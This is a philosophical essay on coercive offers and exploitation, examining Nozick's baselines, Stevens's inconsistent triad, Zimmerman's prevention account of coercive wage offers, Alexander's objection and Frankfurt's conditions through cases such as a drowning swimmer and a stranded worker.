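# Coercive Offers and the Exploitation of Desperate People by Far Better-Resourced Agents

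## Threats, offers, coercion and exploitation

A coercive offer is a proposal that improves the recipient's position but, some philosophers argue, still coerces them. For example, a boat owner comes across a swimmer drowning far from shore. A rescue would take only a little fuel and a few minutes, but the boat owner will do it only in exchange for the swimmer's life savings. The swimmer agrees and lives. Both gain from the deal, yet the boat owner seems to have wronged the swimmer. Some philosophers would call the wrong coercion, because the swimmer had no real choice. Others would call it exploitation, because the boat owner did nothing to create the danger and only charged far too much for the rescue.

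David Zimmerman's *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) uses a version of this case in asking the larger question of whether an employer coerces a worker who must choose between a badly paid job and starving. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had argued that where there is no choice there is coercion. Robert Nozick, a libertarian, had replied that such a worker chooses voluntarily so long as everyone else acted voluntarily and within their rights. The swimmer's case is simpler because disputes about wages also involve other issues, especially property and history.

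### The terms of the bargain

The boat owner has made a proposal, which in this literature means a statement by one party of what it will do if the other does or does not do something. The term covers both threats and offers because they share this form. Unlike the everyday word, it does not suggest that the proposal can be turned down, as Scott Anderson points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. "Your money or your life" is robbery when a man in an alley proposes it, but Anderson adds in the encyclopedia's main entry on coercion that a pharmaceutical company might propose the same thing as a life-saving offer.

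Maximilian Kiener's *Coercion* gives the usual short definitions. A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Both definitions require a baseline, the situation against which "better off" and "worse off" are measured. Much of the argument about coercive offers is about which situation should serve as the baseline.

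In the economics of exchange, a party's reservation price is the worst price at which that party would still rather deal than not (Zimmerman writes of a "minimum transfer price"). The surplus is the total gain a bargain creates, measured from each side's reservation price. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller would accept $50 or more for an old television, and a buyer would pay up to $100. If they settle on $75, each gains $25, and the surplus is $50.

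The range is much wider at sea. The boat owner's reservation price is the fuel and lost time, perhaps $50, while the swimmer's is everything the swimmer has. Any price in between leaves both better off than no deal, and the boat owner has named the top of the range. The swimmer is a desperate party, someone whose only alternative to accepting a proposal is a severe loss such as death, hunger or destitution. Desperation widens the range because the swimmer can't refuse the boat at any price, whereas a television buyer can walk away at $101.

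### Nozick's two baselines

Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion" set the framework that nearly everyone since has used or attacked. In Anderson's simplified version, P coerces Q into not doing something when P, wanting to prevent the act, credibly tells Q that it will have a consequence that makes it less attractive than refraining, and Q refrains partly to avoid that consequence. On this account, a failed attempt is not coercion. Read loosely, the description also fits the boat owner, who wants the swimmer not to refuse, attaches drowning to refusal, and succeeds. It also fits many ordinary sales. Nozick therefore needed a way to tell threats from offers, and he based it on the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

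Anderson describes the test as splitting a proposal into its two halves and comparing the half the recipient likes less with the baseline. A robber's victim dislikes the half that runs "keep your wallet and I will hurt you". This is worse than the baseline, since people normally keep their wallets without being hurt, so the robber is making a threat. A travel agent's customer dislikes the half that runs "pay nothing and get no holiday". That is how things normally stand, so the travel agent is making an offer. The swimmer dislikes "keep your savings and drown", but would have drowned anyway without the boat, so this proposal is also an offer.

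"Expected" can mean predicted, as when we expect the sun to rise, or morally required, as when we expect people to keep their promises. The two meanings usually lead to the same answer, but Nozick constructed two cases in which they lead to different ones.

In Nozick's better-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning for reasons unrelated to anything the slave has done. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave will perform some task. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since the slave would escape a beating that was coming anyway, but it is a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beatings and no slavery. Nozick thought that the owner coerces the slave, so the moral baseline must apply in this case.

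The other case supports the opposite choice of baseline. An addict regularly buys a dose from the same dealer for $20. One day the dealer refuses to supply drugs unless the addict beats somebody up. (In Nozick's text the beating replaces the $20. Zimmerman's retelling keeps the price and adds a disagreeable task, but Nozick's verdict is the same.) If we suppose that morality requires the dealer not to supply drugs at all, the addict loses nothing against that baseline. Nozick still counted the proposal as a threat, because it takes away the $20 dose on which the addict was relying. He contrasted it with a proposal from a stranger who appears after the police have arrested the usual dealer. The stranger had nothing to do with the arrest and proposes drugs in return for the same beating. This proposal is an offer, because the addict no longer has a $20 dose to lose.

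When the usual course of events differs from the morally required one, Nozick used whichever the recipient prefers as the baseline for deciding whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. In his examples, the slave prefers the morally required course and the addict prefers the usual one.

| Proposal | Against the expected course of events | Against the morally required course of events | Baseline the recipient prefers | Result under Nozick's rule |
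|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave: do the task or take the beating | Offer | Threat | Morally required | Threat |
| Addict: do the task or go without | Threat | Offer | Expected | Threat |
| Swimmer: pay your life savings or drown | Offer | Threat, if the boat owner owes a rescue | Morally required | Threat, if the boat owner owes a rescue |

Zimmerman, following Harry Frankfurt, objected that a baseline built on what the proposer normally does can turn an ordinary price rise into a threat, even when the customer can buy for less next door. Michael Gorr questioned why the rule counts the recipient's preferences only when the two baselines diverge. But if those preferences always counted, far too many proposals would count as coercive. As Anderson observes, an idle employee would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, so by that standard a manager's warning about dismissal would be coercive.

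Whether the swimmer faces a threat or an offer depends on the "if" in the table. Daniel Lyons (1975), in *Welcome Threats and Coercive Offers*, reports Nozick's remark that readers who think people should rescue the drowning for nothing will judge "rescue for your fortune" to be a threat. Readers who think rescue is a kindness will judge it an offer. Anderson points out that, on rights-based accounts of coercion, if refusing an easy rescue violates nobody's rights, a rescuer can demand an exorbitant sum without threatening, and therefore without coercing. Under Nozick's account, we can't decide whether the boat owner coerces the swimmer until we have settled what strangers owe each other.

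### Stevens's inconsistent triad

Robert Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, put the whole dispute into three sentences, each of which has something to be said for it:

- Coercion requires a threat.
- Some offers coerce.
- No proposal is both a threat and an offer.

These claims cannot all be true, so everyone in the debate has to reject at least one. If an offer coerces, and coercion requires a threat, then that offer is also a threat, which contradicts the last claim.

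Three claims cannot all be true: some offers coerce, only threats coerce, and no proposal is both a threat and an offer. Most writers reject the first. H. J. McCloskey, whom Stevens quotes, tied coercion to threats and distinguished it from bribes, rewards and other inducements. Alan Wertheimer also held that only threats coerce, and only when the proposer threatens to leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be and the recipient has no reasonable choice but to give in. Nozick, on Stevens's reading, rejects the third claim, since the slave owner's proposal is an offer by one baseline and a threat by the other. Stevens and Zimmerman reject the second, though Zimmerman counts an offer as coercive only when the person making it actively keeps the recipient from something better.

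Stevens defends the distinction between threats and offers by comparing how good complying and refusing would each be for the recipient, with and without the proposal. An offer improves one of these actions and leaves the other unchanged, while a threat worsens one and leaves the other unchanged. Without the boat owner's proposal, giving up their savings would gain the drowning swimmer nothing; with it, doing so would save the swimmer's life. Refusing means drowning either way. The boat owner therefore makes an offer, and by the same reasoning so does the slave owner. Stevens puts proposals that improve one action and worsen the other ("$10 if you do it, death if you don't") in a separate category, called "throffers".

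Stevens's tests also have trouble with the case in which the addict has no other supplier. They classify the dealer's new terms as a throffer, but Stevens admits that "offer" seems the better description, because the dealer has simply changed what he asks in exchange for the drugs.

Stevens uses blackmail to argue against the moral baseline. One blackmailer threatens to tell the newspapers about an affair, which the blackmailer ought to keep quiet. Another threatens to tell the police about an attempt to pervert the course of justice, which an honest citizen ought to report. We call both proposals threats, so Stevens infers that we cannot be judging them by what the proposer ought to do. This argument counts against anyone who uses the moral baseline alone, but less against Nozick. He can reply that the guilty victim prefers the expected course of events, in which the blackmailer presumably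 stays silent, so Nozick's rule selects that baseline and classes the proposal as a threat.

To argue that some offers are coercive, Stevens compares two highwaymen who each hold a traveller at gunpoint. The first says "Your money or your life." The second says "I am going to kill you," and some time later, with the gun still raised, "Your money or your life." The first traveller expected to keep both his money and his life, so he has received a threat. The second expected to die and now has a way to live, so he has received a very welcome offer. Stevens finds no moral difference between the two robberies. Nobody would accept the second highwayman's defence in court that he had only widened his victim's options. Since coercion is a wrong that calls for justification, Stevens concludes that it would be strange if only one of the highwaymen had coerced his victim.

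That seems right about highwaymen, but it is much less clear that it helps the swimmer. The second highwayman's offer is welcome only because he had already aimed a gun and announced that he would kill the traveller. One could say that the coercion lay in those acts, and that the offer was only his way of profiting from them. Anderson makes a similar point about Zimmerman's cases, and suspects that the quarrel over coercive offers may be "more verbal than substantive". The boat owner has neither threatened the swimmer nor caused the danger. The parallel would hold if the boat owner had pushed the swimmer in. Zimmerman does call that version coercive, but considers a boat owner who merely happens along an exploiter.

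### What hangs on the label

The *Exploitation* entry defines exploiting someone as taking unfair advantage of them, which can happen in a bargain that leaves both sides better off. It contrasts a mugger with a seller who charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The mugger's victim would have been better off if the mugger had never appeared, while the hiker would have been far worse off without the seller. In this respect, the drowning swimmer resembles the hiker, and the slave resembles the mugger's victim.

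People who call a proposal coercive ordinarily object to its being made at all, as with the highwayman's threat, while those who call a proposal exploitative object to its terms. The hiker objects to the $1,000 price, and a fair price would resolve the complaint.

According to Kiener, coercion invalidates a person's consent to sex or to a medical procedure, and it normally lessens the blame for damage the person does under pressure. A coerced swimmer would therefore owe the boat owner nothing. The effect depends on how grave the pressure is and what it gets the person to do. Someone who kills because another person threatened to break a window is still fully to blame. Mitchell Berman, whom Kiener cites, concluded that "coercion" has no single meaning across these settings, and that pressure may be coercive enough to make an interference wrongful without being coercive enough to reduce blame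 or cancel consent.

Exploitation need not undermine consent. The hiker knows the water's price and what it is worth, and no one has lied or used force. In *Exploitation's grounding problem*, Benjamin Ferguson (2024) considers a used smartwatch whose fair price is $75. Its owner may sell it to a neighbour for $20, or give it away, and the neighbour does no wrong by taking it. Ferguson argues that if people can waive a fair price like this, then valid consent to unfair terms removes the wrong of the unfairness, and many textbook cases of exploitation are not wrong. Most philosophers who write about exploitation locate its wrong in the unfair terms themselves and would resist this conclusion. The smartwatch is also an easy case, because its owner is not desperate.

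Ferguson does not extend this leniency to the boat owner. If the boat owner had a duty to help, leaving the swimmer in the water would be a wrong, so the demand for money is a threat to commit that wrong, and the swimmer's agreement is void. Without the duty, this argument that the demand is coercive fails. On Ferguson's view, the choice of label can therefore determine whether the boat owner did anything wrong.

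Others tie the coercion label less closely to whether the promise binds. Zimmerman thought the swimmer's promise was probably just as void whether the boat owner had happened by or had thrown the swimmer in, since terms that grossly unfair could defeat a promise without any coercion. Lyons noted an opposing argument that even a promise to a kidnapper may bind, because parents whose word meant nothing to kidnappers could not use it to get their children back. If either view is right, calling the rescue coercive does not by itself settle whether the swimmer should pay. Zimmerman cared about the label for a different reason. He thought coercion was wrong because it undermines freedom, and he wanted to know who had taken the freedom away.

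## Zimmerman's account of offers that coerce by blocking alternatives

Nozick answered the question about wages by asking whether everyone acted within their rights. Zimmerman rejected this approach because he wanted a definition of coercion that doesn't mention rights or duties. He asked instead whether the recipient of an offer could have been in a better situation, and whether the person making the offer kept them out of it.

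### The case against a moral definition

One of Zimmerman's objections is that defining coercion by rights makes the old dispute over whether employers coerce workers pointless. Socialists and defenders of the free market both treated coercion as a fault in an economic system, and both believed they were arguing about freedom. On Nozick's definition, nobody can say whether employers coerce workers without first deciding whether employers are entitled to their property. Anyone who had decided that would already know most of what they wanted to know about the justice of the system, and would have little reason to ask about coercion.

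This does not show that the definition is false. Zimmerman admits that both sides might have misunderstood what they were arguing about. A concept can also be useful even if it depends on rights. For example, we can't call something theft without knowing who owned it, but the word still describes how the thief wronged the owner.

Zimmerman's better argument concerns why coercion is wrong. Nozick can explain the slave's case by pointing out that the owner has a duty not to beat the slave, and that his offer makes conditional what he owes the slave unconditionally. Zimmerman agrees that the owner breaks this duty, but objects that the explanation leaves out freedom. It also fails to cover the drug dealer who suddenly demands more for the addict's usual dose. The dealer has no duty to supply drugs, so Nozick needs a separate explanation of what is wrong with coercing the addict, whereas Zimmerman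 wanted one explanation for both cases.

Zimmerman asks in what sense a highwayman's victim is unfree. The victim would rather lose his money than his life, so in handing over the money he does what he most wants to do in the circumstances. Zimmerman answers that the victim wanted not to face that choice at all, and the highwayman frustrated this desire. A utilitarian will object to the frustration itself, and a Kantian will object that the highwayman uses the victim's preferences as a mere means and ignores his capacity to set his own ends. Neither objection requires first settling what rights the victim had.

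Some coercion also seems to involve no wrongdoing. Zimmerman borrows from Lyons the case of a donor who has supported a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and the demand is just, yet the threat is coercive. Kiener describes a police officer who says, "Drop the gun or I will shoot." Anyone who thinks only wrongful proposals coerce must deny that the donor and the officer are coercing anyone. The donor's case is less of a problem for Nozick, because he also counts a proposal as a threat if refusing it would leave someone worse off than they would be in the expected course of events.

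Two decades later, in *Taking liberties*, Zimmerman (2002) still defended this position and extended it from coercion to liberty in general. He argued that if we define liberty by prior rights, its value becomes merely "derivative".

### How much pressure coercion takes

For a threat to coerce, the victim must have considerably more to lose by refusing than by giving in. Zimmerman writes this as an inequality:

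u(A and not-T) − u(not-A and T) ≥ n

Here u is the utility of an outcome for the recipient, A is the act the proposer demands, and T is the threatened consequence. Zimmerman calls n the "coercion-utility threshold", the smallest difference that is enough for coercion.

In the highwayman case, A is handing over the money and T is death, so the difference is enormous. If someone says "Your money or I'll tie your shoelaces together", the difference is negative, since most people would rather retie their shoes than pay. In Zimmerman's borderline case, someone threatens to throw ink on a person's $200 white blazer unless the person pays $199. Paying leaves the victim about a dollar better off than refusing, so this is coercion only if n is extremely low. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about this case and doubts that anyone could fix n precisely.

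He keeps moral duties out of this calculation too. Someone who lies under threat has a better excuse than someone who kills under the same threat. Zimmerman prefers to explain the difference by saying that the threat coerces both people but the killer had a duty to resist it. If we instead counted the wrongness of killing against complying, the total would fall below n, and the killer would not have acted under coercion.

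The inequality measures only pressure. It gives the same result for a drowning swimmer whether the boat owner pushed the swimmer in or was just passing, because refusing means death either way. Zimmerman therefore needs something else to separate coercion from exploitation.

### Feasibility and prevention

Zimmerman takes what normally happens as the pre-proposal situation, so he concedes that the slave owner makes an offer. He adds that for some proposals, such as the highwayman's, the better comparison is with what the recipient could have done without the proposal. In his account, the slave owner's offer is coercive because the slave would like to move from the daily beating to the owner's new terms, but would much rather have started as a free person.

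Almost everyone who receives an offer would rather have started from a different situation. Zimmerman must therefore limit which alternatives count. He cannot do this by asking what morality requires, as Nozick did, so he sets two conditions.

The alternative has to be feasible, given the history, technology and economy of the time. A doctor who charges for the best existing drug does not coerce a patient who would prefer a cure that nobody has invented. Costs make this condition harder to apply. Freeing the slave would cost the owner far more than he would willingly bear, yet emancipation is plainly feasible. Dismissing that cost on the ground that the owner ought to free the slave would make the account depend on duties again. Zimmerman instead makes the treatment of costs depend on what the offeror has done. The cost of giving the recipient something counts against feasibility if the offeror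 merely fails to give it, but not if the offeror actively keeps the recipient from it.

Whether an offer is coercive therefore depends mostly on Zimmerman's other requirement, the prevention condition. The offeror must actively prevent the recipient from being in the feasible situation that the recipient strongly prefers. Zimmerman explains this condition with a pair of cases about two employers on an island, which come from the philosopher Stephen Stich.

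In one version, an employer kidnaps a worker from the mainland and abandons him on the beach near his factory, on an island where all the jobs are much worse than those at home. The next day the employer returns and proposes that he won't let the worker starve if the worker takes one of these jobs. In the other version, a rival who owns the island's only other factory reaches the stranded worker before the kidnapper returns. The rival's jobs are just as bad, and he makes the same kind of proposal.

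Both proposals are offers, since a terrible job is better than starving on a beach. Zimmerman also allows that both employers exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him. If the wage is unfairly low, both employers wrong the worker by offering it, and the kidnapper also wronged him by putting him in a position where he would have to accept it.

The comparison is well designed because the worker's plight, the wage and the pressure to accept are the same in both versions, so they cannot explain why only one employer seems to coerce. Anderson replies that the coercion lies in the kidnapping, not in the job offer. Zimmerman could answer that the kidnapping only got the worker onto the island, and that the employer still needed the offer to get him into the factory.

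Zimmerman considers two reasons someone might say that the rival coerces too. The first is that a worker washed ashore by a storm would be just as unable to look for a better wage, and so just as unfree in practice. Zimmerman accepts this, but he is asking whether employers make workers unfree, and this worker is unfree because of a storm. The second is that, as some people think, failing to help can be as bad as harming. If they are right, the rival may be as much to blame for not taking the worker home as the kidnapper is for abducting him, but it would not follow that the rival has done what the kidnapper did.

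### Harder cases of prevention

An offeror can satisfy the condition without having removed the recipient from the better situation. A slave owner who did not enslave the person himself still satisfies it if he stops the slave from escaping. In another variation on the drowning case, someone knows that a person who cannot swim is going boating, and takes the life-jacket out of its compartment. If the boat later capsizes and whoever took the life-jacket offers an easy rescue in return for the drowning person's life savings, Zimmerman regards the offer as coercive, even though the offeror neither pushed the person in nor caused the accident.

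Monopoly cases are more difficult. Suppose a trader quietly buys up all the penicillin and offers some to an infected patient at an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that the trader coerces the patient. Now suppose an accident destroys all the penicillin in the world except one trader's stock, and this trader charges the same outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that this trader only exploits the patient. The patients have the same infection and pay the same price to the only available seller, but the cases differ in how the trader became the only seller.

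Zimmerman then asks whether the offeror's intention matters, using an example of two prosecutors who each charge a defendant with heroin trafficking. Prosecutor A believes the case is strong, and realises only after bringing the charge that the defendant might give evidence against accomplices in return for being allowed to plead guilty to mere possession. Prosecutor B believes the case is weak on both charges, but knows the defendant does not realise how weak. B brings the trafficking charge to frighten the defendant into pleading guilty to possession.

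Both prosecutors keep the defendant from what the defendant would most like, which is to face no charge. But only B's offer seems coercive to Zimmerman. He concludes that coercion sometimes requires an intention to make the recipient vulnerable to the offer. He admits that he doesn't know whether it always does, or why it should in only some cases.

These cases support Zimmerman less than he thinks. He calls intention the only salient difference between the prosecutors, but B also exploits the defendant's ignorance of the evidence. Many people would add that a prosecutor should not bring a charge he doubts he can prove. If that is why B's offer seems coercive, the example favours the moral definition Zimmerman set out to replace.

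### From the island to the labour market

Zimmerman's main thesis applies the two conditions to wages. A wage offer is coercive if and only if there is a feasible pre-proposal situation that workers would strongly prefer to their actual one, and capitalists prevent them from having it. He leaves room for further requirements about rationality, credibility and perhaps intention. He assumes that most wage proposals in the history of capitalism have been genuine offers. A worker close to starvation in an early industrial city would have felt lucky to get one, and most workers in a welfare state would rather have a job than live on benefits.

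Whether the mill owners' offers were coercive depends on the alternatives workers had at the time. Zimmerman suggests that in eighteenth-century Europe, people who had recently moved to the mills may have been better off in the villages, before the enclosure of common land destroyed communal life there. The offers were coercive as long as some viable rural communities remained and capitalists prevented workers from returning to them.

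Productivity eventually rose so far that some workers were better off than they would have been in the old villages or under a socialism attempted too early. No better system was available to them, so their wages were not coercive when measured against alternatives outside capitalism. But if a humane socialism in which workers really control their workplaces has since become feasible, then one of the two conditions holds again, even for workers with relatively good jobs.

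On Zimmerman's account, wage offers could stop being coercive and later become coercive again even while pay kept improving, because he compares a job with what the worker could have had, not with a fixed standard of decent work. He notes that Marx's view of capitalism as a necessary stage on the way to socialism complicates this. If Marx was right, workers who would have done better under some other system of their own day might still prefer capitalism for the sake of later generations, and then perhaps their employers did not coerce them.

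Competition raises another problem. In a perfectly competitive labour market, every employer offers the same wage for the same work. If we imagine the world without one employer's offer, which Zimmerman calls subtracting the "act-token", the worker faces the same choice as before, so that employer seems to have made no difference. If we imagine it without the whole practice of offering the market wage, which he calls subtracting the "act-type", the worker might be living under socialism. Where socialism is the better alternative, a wage offer in a competitive market can be coercive only if we subtract the type.

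In the case of punishment, Nozick preferred to subtract only the token, the individual act of punishment, rather than the whole practice. If we compare a threat to punish a crime with a world without any punishment, that world may be so terrible that the threat turns into an offer. Zimmerman replies that Nozick's only stated objection to this comparison is that we don't know what such a world would be like, and he sees no reason to avoid the comparison where we do know. He thinks this partly vindicates the Marxist emphasis on classes, since an individual employer's offer can be coercive because of what employers do in general. It does not show that classes are agents in their own right.

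Employers mostly act together when they block alternatives. Zimmerman's examples include breaking unions, lobbying for laws that weaken them, threatening to move factories to places without them, and resisting safety regulations. He also describes workers and local supporters in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steelworks from the conglomerate that was closing it. A study had found the plan essentially viable, but the group could not raise the capital. If investors who refuse to fund such a plan are preventing an alternative, their refusal helps to show that wage offers are coercive, but if they are only declining to help a competitor, the offers are at most exploitative. Zimmerman does not say which description is correct.

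Sergey Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, doubts that capitalists could close the capital market to a profitable cooperative, because somebody will finance whatever makes money. He also thinks Zimmerman's account has a problem whether or not prevention must be intentional. If employers can prevent an alternative without intending to, ordinary business counts as prevention and the prevention condition rules out very little. If they must intend it, competitive labour markets are not coercive and Zimmerman agrees with the libertarians after all. Tretyakov concludes that the account is incoherent.

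That is too harsh. Union-busting is deliberate, and Zimmerman says that if the account did require intention, intention would usually be easy to establish in the case of wages. He may be wrong, but that depends on what employers have done and why, and a definition can be coherent even if few real cases satisfy it.

Zimmerman never claims that capitalist employers coerce their workers. He leaves open whether a better system is feasible and whether capitalists are preventing it, since both are large empirical questions. Even if the answer to both is yes, he says, this shows only that there is a moral objection to capitalists' wage offers, and other considerations might outweigh that objection.

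### Alexander's objection

In *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), the legal philosopher Lawrence Alexander argued that every offer is coercive by Zimmerman's definition. Suppose a university offers Alexander $10,000 a week to teach. He would strongly prefer to write cheques on the university's bank account without teaching, and the university actively prevents him from doing so. The offer therefore satisfies both of Zimmerman's conditions and counts as coercive, even though the job is very well paid.

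The same reasoning contradicts Zimmerman's own verdicts. The rival employer on the island would stop the stranded worker from seizing the factory deed, and the trader whose penicillin survived the accident would stop the patient from grabbing it. Zimmerman says neither coerces, so he must mean a narrower kind of prevention than the one he states.

Alexander does not think the feasibility condition can help, because it is unclear which features of an economy to treat as fixed when deciding what is economically possible. And if both capitalism and socialism are possible, capitalists coerce workers who would do better under socialism, while socialists coerce people who would have become rich under capitalism.

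He sees only three ways to distinguish preventing something from merely not providing it, and finds trouble in each:

- **Acts and omissions.** To prevent is to act, and to fail to provide is to do nothing. But the rival employer does act when he keeps the worker out of his safe, and Zimmerman says that he doesn't coerce.
- **Moral rights.** The rival does not prevent anything in the relevant sense, because the contents of the safe are rightfully his. This gives the desired verdict, but it makes coercion depend on who has a right to what.
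- **A world without the offeror.** The rival prevents the worker from having something if the worker would have had it in a world without him. A factory that the rival built would not exist in that world, so he merely fails to provide it. Land and clean air would exist, so by keeping them to himself he prevents the worker from having them.

This last test does not rely on rights, but Alexander argues that it implies that coercion is almost everywhere. If the rival owns all the land and the worker must work for him, the rival's offer is coercive, and if the worker owns it all instead, the worker's offer is coercive. If they divide it equally, each may coerce the other, since each would have had the whole island without the other. Every economic system must allocate scarce land, so every system will contain coercive offers. Alexander concludes that we should judge capitalism and socialism by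 whether they distribute property justly, and stop arguing about which one coerces.

### Zimmerman's reply

In *More on Coercive Wage Offers* (1983), Zimmerman gives two answers to Alexander. One is that Alexander should have compared the value to the recipient of accepting the offer with the expected value of *trying* to reach the alternative, which may fail. For example, a professor who earns $10,000 a week would be foolish to give that up to try to get at the money in the university's bank account. Zimmerman adds that the less exploitative an offer is, the less likely it is that any attempt to escape will look much better than accepting.

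Suppose, using invented numbers, that returning to the mainland is worth 1,000 to the stranded worker, and that an attempt has a one in ten chance of succeeding and would leave him no worse off if it failed. Trying is then worth 100. If the factory job is worth 20, he would strongly prefer to try, and the offer may be coercive, but if the job is worth 150, he would rather stay.

Now suppose that the employer posts guards on the beach and cuts the worker's chance of success to one in a hundred. Trying is then worth only 10, less than the bad job, so the offer is no longer coercive. That can't be right, since the employer has only become better at keeping the worker there. Zimmerman could solve this problem by calculating the chance as it would be without the offeror's interference. But the professor's cheques would all clear without the university's interference, so the absurd result would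 return, and only the prevention condition could block it.

Zimmerman's other answer is to narrow that condition. The offeror must stop the recipient from producing or procuring the better situation independently, alone or with other people's help. Merely stopping the recipient from taking the offeror's resources is not enough. In a new version of the island case, the stranded worker rejects the rival employer's offer and starts to build a boat out of unclaimed material on the beach, but the rival sends his henchmen to smash it. The rival now coerces the worker too, as he would if he foresaw the attempt and quickly acquired all the boat-building material on the island. He does not coerce the worker by merely locking his factory. Similarly, the university's job offer is not coercive because the university only stops Alexander from taking its money.

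Zimmerman gives two reasons for using such a strict test of coercion. Critics of capitalism will have a more convincing case if they can show coercion even by this test. The test also separates three things that may differ morally: not giving people something, stopping them from taking it, and stopping them from making it for themselves.

Zimmerman then accepts something close to Alexander's test of a world without the offeror, with two changes, one of which deals with monopoly. A trader who holds all the penicillin can keep it from a patient only by refusing to hand it over or stopping the patient from taking it. This is true however the trader acquired it, so nothing at the moment of sale distinguishes a coercive monopolist from an exploitative one. Zimmerman therefore considers whether the trader acted earlier to acquire the whole supply. A trader who received it all as a gift exploits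 the patient but does not coerce them.

The other change deals with a factory owner who plans to sell a factory that he built himself. When he learns that the buyer represents some of his workers, who want to run it as a cooperative, he refuses to sell, to discourage such cooperatives. Without this owner the factory would not exist, so by Alexander's test he has merely failed to provide it. Zimmerman insists that the owner has prevented the workers from having it, because he would have sold it in the normal course of events. Zimmerman compares this with withholding food from an infant, which we call killing the infant and not just letting it die.

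Zimmerman responds to Alexander's advice to stop arguing about coercion by pointing out that defenders of capitalism were the ones who claimed that their system better protects liberty. Socialists could answer that claim by showing that capitalism and socialism coerce about equally, even if this proved nothing about justice.

### Whether the reply needs moral premises

The narrower condition blocks Alexander's absurd result by distinguishing between what the recipient tries to take from the offeror and what the recipient tries to get independently. To draw that distinction, we need some way to tell what belongs to the offeror. The boat's timber was "unheld", but if the rival had owned the beach and everything on it, smashing the boat would have looked more like locking the factory.

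Two cases in a footnote to Zimmerman's 1981 paper illustrate the problem. He credits them to an editor of the journal. In the first, a woman who needs a car to earn her living saves and borrows to buy one, and uses it for years until a man steals it. He then offers to return it if she will perform a moderately disagreeable task. In the second, she stole one of the man's several cars instead of buying one. After many years he finds it, takes it back and makes her the same offer.

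In both cases the man has removed the woman from a situation that she strongly preferred. The only important difference is that he had a right to take the car in one case and not in the other. Most people will say that the thief's offer is coercive, and many will hesitate to say the same of the owner's. Zimmerman hesitates too, but he adds that if his account best explains why coercion is wrong, we may have to give up some intuitions.

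The 1983 reply does not settle the matter, because there are at least three ways to decide what belongs to the offeror. If it is whatever the offeror has a moral right to, Zimmerman distinguishes the two car cases correctly, but he has adopted the moral definition he was trying to avoid. He could instead appeal to legal ownership, which is a matter of fact, but the law once made slaves the property of their owners. A slave who ran away would then be taking something from the owner, and an owner who stopped the escape would not be coercing anyone. Zimmerman could not accept that, since the slave is his leading example of a coercive offer.

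He could also go by physical possession. In both cases the man took the car from the woman who had it, so both offers are coercive. This keeps rights out of the account, and it may be the best choice for Zimmerman, because he never held that all coercion is wrong in the end. He could say that the car's owner coerces the woman who stole it, much as the police officer coerces the gunman, and treat whether the owner may do so as a separate question. But many more offers would then count as coercive. A bank that repossesses a farm and then offers the farmer a job on it would coerce the farmer, however fair the loan had been.

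Zimmerman's treatment of the refused factory sale has a similar weakness. He calls the refusal prevention because the owner would normally have sold. But if another owner has always refused to sell to cooperatives, refusal is the normal course of events for him, so he prevents nothing. He escapes the charge of coercion because he has been hostile to cooperatives for longer. We could avoid this result by letting "normal" mean what owners ought to do, but Zimmerman cannot. The comparison with the infant doesn't help him either, since we may call starving an infant killing partly because its carers owe it food.

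Michael Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, uses a simpler pair of cases to explain why many philosophers have sided with the moral definition. In the first, a private pharmacist charges a reasonable price of $50 for medicine that a customer urgently needs. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 bribe for it. Both customers pay because they have little choice, but only the second pharmacist seems to coerce, apparently because the customer already had a right to the medicine.

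Zimmerman could reply that public pharmacists normally hand over the medicine for free, so the demand for a bribe is a threat by an ordinary, non-moral baseline. That reply works in a country where pharmacists are honest, but where every public pharmacist takes bribes, paying $50 is what normally happens, and the pharmacist is only refusing to hand over medicine in his possession. The customer would have the same complaint, but Zimmerman could no longer call the demand coercion. Garnett grants that a determined search will always find some non-moral difference between such cases, but he argues that the difference matters to us only because of the rights that go with it.

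Zimmerman's distinction is therefore clearest where nobody disputes who owns what, as with a kidnapped worker or driftwood on a beach. In the argument over wages, the ownership of land and capital is itself disputed, so he must either rely on a view about who is entitled to them or accept that people often coerce others by lawfully recovering their own property. The second option fits his aim of separating freedom from justice, but calling an offer coercive would then tell us less about whether the offeror had done wrong.

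At the end of the 1983 reply, Zimmerman concedes that he concentrated on people who coerce and paid too little attention to coercive circumstances. An economic system may force someone to accept a wage even though no person or group forces them to, and he thinks that understanding when this happens may be as important as understanding when one person coerces another.

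## Offers to people with no acceptable alternative

Under Zimmerman's prevention condition, a boat owner who merely happens along does not coerce the person he offers to rescue. Several philosophers think an offer can be coercive even when the person making it did nothing to cause the need. They disagree about what makes such an offer coercive, and therefore about whether a better price would stop it from being coercive.

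### Improper prices and easier terms

Frankfurt's essay "Coercion and Moral Responsibility" (1973) asks when refusing someone a benefit amounts to threatening them. Ordinarily it doesn't. A baker who won't hand over bread without payment threatens nobody. But Frankfurt thought that a refusal becomes a threat when the proposer has the recipient "in his power" and takes improper advantage of it. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a course handout on the essay, lists three conditions:

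- **Dependence.** The recipient cannot readily get the benefit from anyone else.
- **Need.** Without the benefit, the recipient's welfare will get significantly worse.
- **Improper advantage.** The proposer demands an unfair or improper price, which may be a wrongful act.

The boat owner's proposal meets all three conditions. There is no other boat, the swimmer will drown without this one, and a lifetime's savings is an absurd price for $50 of fuel. If the boat owner asked for only the $50, the proposal would not meet the last condition and would be an ordinary offer.

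Frankfurt illustrates the last condition with a judge who tells a convicted thief to pay a $50 fine or go to prison for ten years. The thief depends on the judge and badly needs to stay out of prison, but the fine is a bargain. The judge could properly have asked for much more, so Frankfurt regards the proposal as an offer as well as a threat.

Lyons gives an apparent counterexample to these conditions. A dealer offers an addict heroin in return for committing a crime, and the addict is delighted. The addict may depend on this dealer and need the drug, and a crime is an improper thing to ask for in return, but Lyons denies that the dealer coerces someone so willing.

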